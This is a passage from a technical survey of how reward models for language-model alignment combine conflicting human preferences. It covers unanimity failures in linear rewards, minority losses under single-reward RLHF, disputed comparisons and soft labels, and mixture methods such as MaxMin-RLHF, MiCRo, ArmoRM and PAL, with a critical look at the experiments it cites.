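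The paper proves that this weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, provided that preference shares change smoothly across the space. It also tests the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding near-duplicates changed the output of the standard fit significantly more than that of the weighted fit. With only one prompt and simulated annotators, the test illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how much near-duplicates distort reward models in practice.

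Even in theory, the repair depends on how well similarity is measured. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to find the duplicates but must decide when two answers count as close. A measure that mostly reflects wording might rate an answer as close to its negation. The weights stop extra copies from changing the result, but they don't turn the Borda rule into majority rule. In the story example, the weighted fit still puts B first.

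### Reversing a unanimous preference

If a reward model can give each answer any score, it at least respects unanimous preferences. When every annotator ranks b above c, b does at least as well as c against any third answer and wins their direct comparison, so b's Borda score is higher. But a real reward model computes scores from features of the prompt and the answer, so changing one answer's score changes the scores of others.

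The simplest such model is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Developers get one by freezing a language model's internal representation and training only a final layer on top of it. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the best-fitting linear reward can score one response above another that every annotator prefers. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report an incorrect value in that proof but say the result holds once the value is corrected.

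Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain what goes wrong with an example that needs only one annotator. Suppose that answers have two features, and that the annotator gives the first a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1. There are three answers:

| Answer | Features | Value to the annotator | Score if all weight is on the first feature |
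|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Z | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The annotator prefers Z to Y, but the best-fitting linear reward ranks Z below Y when the squares of its weights must add up to one. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which differs greatly from the others in the first feature, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on that feature.

With one annotator, this happens only because of the limit on the weights. Conflicting votes have a similar effect without an explicit limit. If some annotators prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large reward gap in either direction produces a high loss, so the disagreement keeps the weights small. The model then has to fit many comparisons with small weights. Common comparisons and those with large feature differences have the most influence, and the model can get a unanimous preference wrong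 if it depends on a small difference.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle in a set of guidelines, rather than each person, as a voter that compares answers by its own standard. If the principles are to be helpful and to avoid toxicity, a reward model violates unanimity when it gives a lower reward to an answer that is both more helpful and less toxic than another. Unanimity should be common with only two or three principles, even if it seems rare among people.

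The same paper proves that unanimity can still fail with richer reward models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree. For quadratic rewards, eight answers and three annotators are enough for it to fail. The paper also proves this for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. For deeper networks and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, it is only a conjecture.

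These theorems fix the reward model first and then construct preferences on which it fails. They don't show that any single set of preferences makes every reward model fail, and a network large enough to score each answer independently would get the unanimous pairs right. In the constructions, the two answers in the reversed pair have almost identical features, so their rewards differ very little. Reversing a unanimous preference therefore does less practical harm than it might seem to, unless the features miss a difference that matters to people.

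Under strong assumptions, better data can make a linear reward respect every preference that all voters share. Hollender and Kraiczy represent the difference between the features of two answers as an arrow. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all arrows are equally long, the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, as long as at least two voters differ. If the lengths vary, covering all directions evenly isn't enough, and the reward can go against a majority whether or not the lengths are equal. Rescaling can easily make the lengths equal, but covering hundreds of dimensions evenly would be much harder. Switching to majority labels wouldn't help, because no rule that uses only majority preferences can guarantee a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference.

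The best evidence from human votes comes from Nasipuri and colleagues. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four model-written statements. They used a frozen language model to convert each statement into 768 features, then fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to samples of 500 questions. On average, the reward reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of the other majority preferences.

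Most of these reversals came from the standard fit, not from a lack of information in the features. Using the same features, the paper's method gives each statement an individual correction and searches for weights that keep both the corrections and the number of reversed pairs small. After the researchers dropped the corrections, the remaining linear reward reversed only 0.44 percent of unanimous and 1.72 percent of other majority preferences. But some of the standard fit's majority reversals may result from the Borda rule, as with A and B in the story example, and would occur even if each statement could be scored freely.

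The 2.24 percent figure shows that unanimity failures happen with human votes, but it does not measure how often they happen in deployed systems. Agreement among five people is weak evidence of agreement in a population, since an answer that 80 percent of the population prefers has a one in three chance of winning all five votes. Developers also often train the features together with the final layer, which gives the reward model much more freedom than a linear reward on frozen features, and neither paper tests such a model.

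## Whether that settlement is brittle

The argument that a single reward model turns conflicts into a brittle compromise has four premises:

1. People's preferences conflict for reasons other than error.
2. Fitting one reward model averages the conflicting preferences.
3. The average serves some people badly, or changes sharply when the training conditions change.
4. Optimizing a policy against the average makes this worse.

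Good evidence supports the first premise. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disputes they examined to things like length or a vague prompt. Disagreement is also common among ordinary raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. People who rated the same answer chose different points in 85 percent of cases, although this counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement.

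The second premise is roughly right. With two possible answers, the fitted reward matches the average preference share exactly, and with more answers it matches each answer's average win rate. Averaging is not a fault in itself, since anyone choosing one answer for everybody must combine preferences somehow. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, and the evidence for that premise differs between minority groups, changes in the data mix and disputed comparisons.

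### What a minority group loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They divide the annotators into groups, where group u has a group share of w_u. Let r_u be the reward that fits this group's preferences alone. The group judges any policy π by F_u(π), which is the usual RLHF objective with r_u as the reward. Let π_u be the policy that maximizes F_u, and let π be the policy trained on everybody's preferences. The group's alignment gap is F_u(π_u) − F_u(π), which is what it loses by not having its own policy. The theorem gives a lower bound:

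gap ≥ λ · ε · (1 − w_u) / (64 · β² · L · D²)

The quantity ε measures how unusual the group is. For a single pair of answers, the distance between two groups is the difference between their preference shares. If j is the group furthest from u, then ε is the distance from u to j minus the largest distance from j to any other group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. The theorem assumes a linear reward. D limits the size of its features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L is a constant of the training objective. The guaranteed loss is larger when the group's preferences are more unusual, the group is smaller or the KL penalty is weaker.

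The proof assumes that the fitted reward model's predictions equal the weighted average of the groups' preference shares. This average differs from group u's preferences by at least ε · (1 − w_u). Two reward models that predict different shares must have different weights, which lead to different policies, and any policy other than π_u is worse for group u.

To see how large the loss can be, suppose the starting policy produces two answers, a and b, equally often. 80 percent of annotators have a reward gap of 2 in favor of a, so 88 percent of that group prefer it. The other 20 percent have a gap of 2 in favor of b. Overall, 73 percent of annotators prefer a, and the fitted reward gap is 0.99. Each group's alignment gap then equals β · KL(π ‖ π_u).

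| β | How often the policy produces b | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The example supports the theorem's general conclusion but not its exact form. As β shrinks, the minority's loss levels off at 2, the full difference in reward between the two answers, while a bound proportional to 1/β² would grow without limit. The bound can therefore hold at small β only if L grows too. The printed formula also contains ε · (1 − w_u) to the first power, although the proof sketch uses the square of the distance between rewards. The squared version is safer because, for two groups that almost agree, the true loss shrinks with the square of their difference.

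A more important limitation is that the theorem compares the shared policy with one made for a single group. If two groups have different ideal policies, no shared policy can be ideal for both, however many reward models the developers use. In the example, a policy that treated the groups equally would produce each answer half the time, and each group would lose 0.43 at β = 1. The same limit applies to the paper's remedy, which trains one policy to benefit the worst-off group.

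The loss in the theorem comes from serving different people with one policy, not from an error in the reward model. By equating the fitted model with the average, the proof assumes that the model matches the overall preference shares perfectly, which a scalar reward usually can't do with three or more answers. The case against the standard fit is that most of the loss falls on the minority, which loses 1.00 in the example while the majority loses 0.09.

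One of the paper's experiments is more informative because its two groups had compatible preferences. The model had to continue movie reviews. A simulated majority of 80 percent preferred positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while a minority of 20 percent preferred short reviews and hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review would please both groups. But after standard RLHF, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The paper's remedy produced reviews that were both positive and short, so a single policy could have served the two groups better.

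Averaging alone doesn't explain this failure. If the majority is indifferent to length, the overall vote should still lean slightly toward short reviews. Perhaps longer reviews had more room for praise, which outweighed the weak preference for brevity. The votes came from a sentiment classifier and a length rule, so the experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it happens when people vote.

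### Changing the mix of annotators

If each group's preferences stay the same, the average changes smoothly with the group shares, but the trained policy can change abruptly. If, with the same two opposed groups, the group that prefers a grows from 48 to 52 percent of the annotators, the overall preference share for a rises from 48.5 to 51.5 percent. At β = 1, the share of the time that the policy produces a also rises from 48.5 to 51.5 percent. At β = 0.1 it rises from 35 to 65 percent, and at β = 0.01 from 0.2 to 99.8 percent.

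If a large panel judged every pair and only the majority's choice were recorded, the recorded winner would switch from b to a as soon as the group passed 50 percent. The reward gap would then jump from strongly favoring b to strongly favoring a, and the policy would change sharply even at β = 1. So the settlement is fragile when opposing groups are almost equal in size and either the labeling or the optimization amplifies small leads. The same change in the mix would matter much less if one group were much larger than the other.

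In experiments based on Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups of users, with different instructions for each group. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy overall |
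|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

As the ratio of majority to minority rises from 1:1 to 10:1, accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.420, while accuracy for the majority rises only from 0.668 to 0.716. Most of the minority's loss occurs by 2:1, as expected if the groups hold opposite and equally strong preferences on many pairs, because two thirds of the votes are then enough to decide the order. Every single-group accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.004, which suggests 250 test comparisons per group. If so, each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, and the further decline after 2:1 could be partly chance.

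The overall accuracy is the simple average of the two groups' accuracies, so it gives the groups equal weight even when the training data do not. Developers usually test a reward model on data drawn in the same way as the training data. Weighted by the 10:1 mix, the overall accuracy would be 0.689, almost the same as the 0.686 for evenly mixed groups. A developer looking only at that number would not notice that the reward model now predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance.

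As in the theorem, some of the loss in this test is unavoidable for any single score, because when the groups disagree about a pair, any ordering is right for one group and wrong for the other. But if both groups judged the same test pairs, these disagreements alone would make one group's loss equal the other's gain. The minority lost 28 percentage points and the majority gained 5, so some of the minority's loss may have come from pairs where the groups agree, which is harder to defend as a compromise.

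Evidence from real people suggests smaller effects. Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from one demographic group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's ratings. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with ratings from liberals than from conservatives, and 0.046 higher with ratings from White participants than from Black participants. In each case, the models that scored better were trained on ratings from the group that judged the original answers more harshly.

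For comparison, training on toxicity ratings from all participants lowered toxicity by 0.242, and training on emotional-awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083. Replacing one group of raters with another therefore changed toxicity by about a seventh as much as training did, but changed emotional awareness by more than half as much. The researchers compared only unmixed groups of raters, so they could not have detected a sudden change at some mix of the two.

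These groups are also much less unified than the ones in the theory. Within each group, agreement about toxicity had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average differences between groups were modest too. According to the extended version of the study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. Demographic groups whose members disagree this much cannot behave like two blocs that switch the outcome when one gains a narrow lead. Groups defined by their preferences might, but this study did not test for them.

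### Disputed comparisons

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar rewards when people disagree about which is better, and very different rewards when people agree. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on human votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each new pair of answers, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability that the answer with the higher reward would be preferred.

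| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Most annotators chose a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

On MultiPref, the reward models left as large a gap between the scores of two responses when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the gap was slightly smaller for disputed pairs. Both sets of models gave smaller gaps to pairs that most annotators considered tied, but their scores hardly distinguished pairs with a clear winner from pairs on which people had strong but opposite preferences.

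The small number of votes makes this result look somewhat worse than it is. Some of the "agreed" pairs would divide a larger panel, so even a perfect reward model would show a smaller difference between the rows than one might expect. But a perfect model should still show some difference on MultiPref, and these models show almost none.

Equal rewards can represent an even split, so the use of a single score is not obviously the cause. The reward models didn't learn to predict from the text which new pairs would divide people. Whatever the cause, a policy optimized against these rewards will favor one side of a dispute as strongly as it favors an answer everyone likes.

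To fix this, the paper uses a reward model that predicts both a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, so the difference between two answers' rewards follows a normal distribution. The probability that this difference is within 0.5 of zero is the predicted share of ties. Differences of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction count as slight preferences, and larger ones as strong preferences. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted shares match the actual votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a similar model and tested it against jailbreaks, but their version doesn't account for ties and assumes the two rewards are independent.

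The researchers tested the repair by measuring how often a reward model rated a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one. Guessing would score 50 percent. With majority labels, the standard model scored 46 percent on MultiPref and 48 percent on HelpSteer2, and the repaired model scored 62 and 58 percent. A version that predicts the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings scored 65 percent. The model with means and variances predicted individual votes as accurately as the standard one. The improvement is modest, however, and the researchers used these models to detect disputes rather than to train a policy.

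Many developers compare policies by having a language model judge their answers, which can hide the problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74 percent of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73 percent of the agreed ones. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent. On ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while answers that asked the user for clarification averaged 6.9. A policy that responded to disputed prompts by refusing or asking a question would therefore tend to score badly.

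*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used far more votes per pair, with 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. The researchers compared the average judgments with the scores of six highly ranked reward models and found correlations between 0.05 and 0.40 across all pairs. In the 65 percent of pairs with the most disagreement, the best model's correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17, and another's fell from 0.17 to 0.02. The researchers conclude that reward models are less well calibrated to human judgments where annotators disagree.

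Much of this drop would occur even if the reward models were equally good on all pairs. The most disputed pairs exclude those with a clear winner, so their average judgments are close together and harder to rank. If the averages were normally distributed and the reward model's errors were the same size on all pairs, this selection alone would reduce a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.22, slightly above the observed 0.17. The low correlations across all 500 pairs are more worrying because they suggest that these reward models predict even average opinion poorly on open-ended prompts, though they don't show that using a single score is the reason.

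### Stronger optimization

The two-group example supports the fourth premise in theory. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 doubles the minority's loss and removes almost all of the majority's loss. As the story-feedback example showed, lowering β also magnifies an advantage that depends only on which other answers were candidates.

The experimental evidence is weaker because the GPT-2 experiment only compares the model before and after training. It shows that optimization can favor one group, but not how the effect depends on β. A direct test would hold the reward model fixed, vary β and measure each group's loss.

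The uniformity of current models is ambiguous as further evidence. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8, on a scale where random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. A policy that always produces the majority's favorite could give such similar answers, but so could one that had learned a few stock phrases from its original training text. The paper does not establish the cause, and the candidates include training data, alignment and memorization.

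### How much of the harm comes from the labels

A rival explanation is that discarding votes before fitting the single reward model does more harm than using a single model. If so, developers could fix much of the problem by keeping soft labels. Ali and colleagues tested this with five versions of their toxicity data, which had about three raters per answer on average. They trained the same seven models on each version with DPO, which uses a single implicit reward.

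| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

With the same training method, keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. At least in this study, the method of combining toxicity ratings mattered more than whether women or men supplied them.

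The researchers attribute this advantage to the preserved disagreement, but averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping every one. Averaging erases disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. It does preserve, to some extent, the strength of people's judgments, which suggests that the advantage comes from there. Another of the study's experiments fits this explanation. The researchers kept every rating but reduced the number of points on the scale, and toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

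The amount of data may also have mattered. Raters fully agreed on only about 15 percent of the answers, so the version restricted to those answers probably had much less training data. Majority voting has a similar problem on a five-point scale, because three raters can choose three different points and leave no majority.

The outcome measure also limits the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts in 85 percent of the cases checked. But a model could become less toxic while ignoring what a minority wants. The study is good evidence that discarding information about ratings can weaken training, but it doesn't test whether soft labels protect minorities.

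The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on all votes are better evidence of what soft labels can do about disputes. On disputed MultiPref pairs, training on all votes lowered the average probability the model gave the preferred answer from about 80 to 66 percent. It lowered the probability almost as much on pairs where annotators agreed, so the model became more cautious in general without learning where people disagree.

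Optimization can undo this caution. Suppose the starting policy produces both answers in a disputed pair equally often, and the reward model gives the pair exactly the average probability. At β = 1, the trained policy would favor one answer by about four to one with majority labels and two to one with all votes. At β = 0.1, the ratios would be over 900,000 to one and nearly 900 to one, so the less favored answer would almost disappear in both cases. Soft labels make a practical difference only if the optimization is mild enough to preserve it. But they still record the split, so developers who notice the problem can raise β and retrain the policy. With majority labels, developers would need the original votes, which they may not have kept.

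## Mixtures of reward models

If annotators fall into a few groups with different preferences, developers who kept the original votes can try to fit one reward model to each group, even if nobody recorded which group each annotator belongs to. This is called a mixture of reward models. It gives each answer several scores, so developers still have to decide how a policy should treat an answer that one group likes and another dislikes.

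### The mixture likelihood

Suppose there are K reward models, r_1 to r_K, with group shares w_1 to w_K that add up to one. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a to b is then

P(a over b) = Σ_k w_k · σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b))

As the earlier two-group examples showed, such a mixture can reproduce preference shares that no single score can, including some Condorcet cycles.

If the data show who cast each vote, the votes of one annotator can be analyzed together. Since each person belongs to one group throughout, the probability of all their choices is

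likelihood = Σ_k w_k · Π_j σ(r_k(preferred answer in comparison j) − r_k(rejected answer in comparison j))

Suppose an annotator has made three comparisons. The first reward model gives their choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.504 and 0.072. If the two models' groups of annotators are equally large, the probability that the annotator belongs to the first group is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.072), or 87.5 percent. Each vote taken separately would give 67, 54 or 75 percent. Nine comparisons of the same kind would raise the probability to 99.7 percent.

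Each group's share of annotators matters when an annotator has cast few votes. If only a tenth of annotators belonged to the first group, the same three choices would give a 44 percent probability that the annotator belonged to it, making the second group more likely. If the dataset doesn't identify annotators, the method has to treat every vote as coming from a new person, and it is doubtful whether it can recover the groups.

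### Expectation-maximization

The group memberships would be easy to work out if the reward models were known, and the reward models would be easy to fit if the memberships were known. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between the two problems:

1. Start with K reward models that differ from each other, and with equal group shares.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each group, as in the example.
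3. Refit each reward model on all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that group. Set each group share to the average membership probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until little changes.

This version uses soft assignment, so the annotator in the example counts seven eighths toward the first reward model and one eighth toward the second. As long as step 3 improves the weighted fit, the likelihood of the data never falls from one round to the next. The procedure may still settle on a local optimum, so the starting point matters. If all the reward models start out identical, they fit every annotator equally well and stay identical.

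Hard assignment places each annotator entirely in the best-fitting group. Chakraborty and colleagues use it in MaxMin-RLHF and compare only the products, without the group shares. Their rule would put the annotator in the example into the first group even if that group made up a tenth of the population. Hard and soft assignment give almost the same result when each annotator has cast many votes. With few votes, hard assignment treats uncertain memberships as certain, which tends to make the groups look more different than they are.

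### Training one policy for the worst-served group

Using several reward models does not by itself protect a minority. In the earlier example, 80 percent of people preferred a and 20 percent preferred b, each group by a reward gap of 2, and the policy trained on a single reward produced b 27 percent of the time at β = 1. If the developers fitted a separate reward model to each group perfectly and then averaged the rewards by group share, the gap would be 1.2 in favor of a, and the policy would produce b only 23 percent of the time.

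Chakraborty and colleagues instead choose the policy π that maximizes

(smallest of the groups' expected rewards) − β · KL(π ‖ starting policy)

This max-min objective follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member. In each training round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, regardless of the group's size, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

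The objective compares reward levels between groups, but the votes only determine the differences between rewards within each group. If the larger group in the example gives a and b rewards of 1 and −1, and the smaller group gives them −1 and 1, the max-min policy produces each answer half the time. Adding 1 to both of the larger group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, yet at β = 1 the max-min policy now produces a only 25 percent of the time, because the larger group looks better off. Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the starting policy. This would give the groups a common zero point but not a common scale, because people who choose less consistently get smaller fitted reward differences, whether or not they care less.

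Less extreme objectives are also possible. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a family of weighted power means that includes the ordinary average and the worst case. Training for such an objective normally has to restart whenever its parameters change. The paper's method breaks the problem into a series of simpler ones that use only weighted sums of the rewards.

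### What the max-min experiments found

To test max-min training, Chakraborty and colleagues again used Tulu2-7B and annotators simulated by GPT-4. They created three pairs of groups with opposite instructions. In one pair, for example, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Each training set had 60 annotators, split evenly between two groups. They set EM to find two groups, and after the fourth round every annotator was in the right one, though preferences this different are about the easiest case for a clustering method.

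GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's instruction. The table shows the trained model's win rate, in percent, for the two groups in each pair.

| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / detailed | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reward models, max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
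| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

For the friendly and unfriendly groups, which the paper calls P3, the average win rate was 56.67 percent with max-min training, 54.24 percent with one reward model on balanced data, and 50.50 percent with one reward model on data split 10:1. Balancing the data therefore accounts for 3.74 of the 6.17 points between the highest and lowest rates, or about 61 percent. Over all three pairs of groups, the proportion is 57 percent. Max-min training also used balanced groups, so the fair comparison is with one reward model on balanced data, which it beat by 2.43 points on P3.

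That gain is well within sampling error. If each of the 50 prompts produces a win or a loss, a win rate near 55 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. The standard error is about 5 points for the average of two groups and about 7 points for the difference between two such averages, so even the full difference of 6.17 points is less than one standard error. Using the same prompts for both methods may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but hardly enough to establish a gain of 2.43 points.

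Max-min training beat the balanced single reward for all six groups, which is weak evidence of a real effect. The gains can't come only from siding with one group. If two groups disagreed about every answer, their win rates would add up to 100 percent, but the max-min rates for P3 add up to 113 percent. Some answers must have pleased both groups more than the original model's answers did, as a short, positive review could please both groups in the earlier GPT-2 experiment.

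An experiment with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority annotators would test mixtures better. EM would have to find a group of five or six among the 60 annotators, and the policy would have to satisfy that group's preferences. It would also be useful to compare the mixture with a single reward model trained on the same clusters, weighted equally. If the single model did as well as the mixture, the benefit would come from finding and rebalancing the groups, and developers could use one reward model.

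### Letting the prompt set the weights

Someone who wants plain facts about a medicine may want a story to be inventive, but fixed group shares apply the same division of opinion to every prompt. MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, therefore replaces the fixed share w_k with a weight w_k(prompt), which a small network called a router calculates. The components can then be criteria that matter more for some prompts than for others, as well as groups of people.

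MiCRo fits the reward models and the router together by gradient descent, without an explicit assignment step. Its loss includes a penalty on uneven weights, to keep any single reward model from dominating. The penalty is fairly strong. With ten reward models, giving one of them all the weight for a prompt adds 1.15 to the loss compared with spreading the weight evenly, while guessing a comparison at random gives a loss of only 0.693.

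In a second stage, the router also reads some context, such as an instruction that the answer should use sophisticated language. For each comparison with context, the method calculates target weights:

target weight of k ∝ w_k(prompt, context) · (probability that r_k gives the recorded choice)^(1/τ)

It then trains the router to predict these targets. With τ = 1, this is the same calculation as soft assignment in EM. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or lower in their experiments, which amounts to hard assignment because even a slightly better component gets nearly all the weight.

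The researchers tested MiCRo with small reward models on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter model. One dataset was HelpSteer2, in which human annotators had rated answers on five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity. The researchers turned the ratings for each criterion into a separate set of comparisons, then pooled the sets. They did the same with RPR, the context dataset of Pitis and colleagues, which has nine criteria. The paper describes both datasets as human-labeled, although GPT-4 Turbo generated the RPR examples. In both datasets, the conflicts come from competing criteria rather than from disagreement between people.

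| Method | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo, with context | 78.3% | 82.2% |

On RPR, the components clearly separated the criteria. One component predicted every clarity comparison correctly but only 28 percent of those on linguistic creativity. Another predicted 28 percent of the clarity comparisons and 95 percent of the linguistic creativity comparisons. The single reward model was more accurate on linguistic creativity (87 percent) than on clarity (47 percent).

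The gain on the human ratings was much smaller. Fixed weights did no better than a single reward, and MiCRo's advantage was two percentage points. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of only about 130 to 185 pairs per criterion, so chance could explain part of that advantage.

MiCRo also had context that the single reward model lacked. A fairer comparison would be with a single network given the same context, like the reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained. The large gain on RPR also depends partly on training data designed to contain contradictory preferences. When Shen and colleagues instead trained on about 700,000 general preference pairs and tested on RPR, the single reward model scored 80.0 percent and MiCRo 81.1 percent.

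### Combining scores for named values

Developers can also decide in advance what each component should measure, instead of discovering the components. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with ArmoRM, which predicts ratings on 19 objectives, such as truthfulness, safety and the readability of code. A gating network then weights each objective according to the prompt, so safety can count for more when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer than when a user wants help with mathematics.

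Most of the 19 ratings rose with the length of the answer. To stop the final score from rewarding length, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, using whatever multiple removes that rating's correlation with verbosity. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings.

ArmoRM averages scores, while the mixture likelihood averages probabilities, and the results can differ considerably. Suppose two components have equal weight and reward gaps of 3 and −1 between answers a and b. Averaging the gaps gives 1, which means a 73 percent preference for a. Averaging the probabilities gives 61 percent, because a large gap can't push a component's probability above one. More importantly, ArmoRM still gives each answer a single score. It may judge answers better than an ordinary reward model, but it can't represent a cycle of preferences either,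 or show when a middling score averages two groups with opposed preferences.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model of the same size that compares two answers directly scored 85.7. ArmoRM improved most over the Bradley–Terry model on difficult chat prompts (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3). Wang and colleagues credit the design, but they also trained on many additional ratings and comparisons, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset of step-by-step mathematics. Training a single reward model on the same data would show how much the separate objectives contributed.

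About 200 annotators in the United States rated one of the main training datasets, and GPT-4 rated the largest. RewardBench treats one answer in every pair as correct, so a higher score on it is weak evidence of how well ArmoRM handles legitimate disagreement. Shen and colleagues also tested ArmoRM on the HelpSteer2 criteria, where it was 71.1 percent accurate, lower than their single reward model.

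### Placing users in a shared space

Mixtures of groups assume that each annotator belongs to one group, but many people have mixed tastes. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents answers as points in a space that the model learns from the votes. Each user also has a point in this space, the ideal point, and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. The earlier example, in which each annotator had an ideal answer length, was a one-dimensional model of this kind. An and Du note that political scientists have long used ideal points to represent voters.

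PAL doesn't learn each ideal point from scratch. It learns K typical points, called prototypes, and places every user at a weighted average of them:

ideal point of user i = Σ_k w_k(i) · prototype k

A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 lies between two prototypes, closer to the first. These weights differ from the membership probability of 0.875 in the EM example, where a person belonged entirely to one group and the probability expressed uncertainty about which one. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt.

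To add a new user, developers can keep the space and the prototypes fixed and estimate only the K weights. This takes far fewer comparisons than training a separate reward model. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, supports this with a theoretical analysis. In the 2024 simulations, PAL needed only a few comparisons from new users to predict their choices about as well as those of users in the training data. With too few comparisons per user, though, models with several prototypes did worse than those with one.

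PAL's gains depend heavily on where the differences between users come from. In one dataset, each simulated user had one of several interests, such as art or mathematics, and accuracy approached 100 percent once the model had as many prototypes as there were interests. For another dataset, the researchers started with real votes on generated images and added color filters to the images, which two artificial groups liked or disliked. When the filter preferences were strongest, PAL reached 95.2 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a reward model that assumed everyone had the same tastes.

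In the next test, which used unaltered human votes on Reddit summaries, modeling the differences between people added less than half a percentage point to accuracy. Accuracy was 59.28 percent with one prototype, 59.66 percent with five and 59.51 percent with ten. For new users, whom the model represented by an average of the existing users, the figures were 59.20, 59.45 and 59.15 percent.

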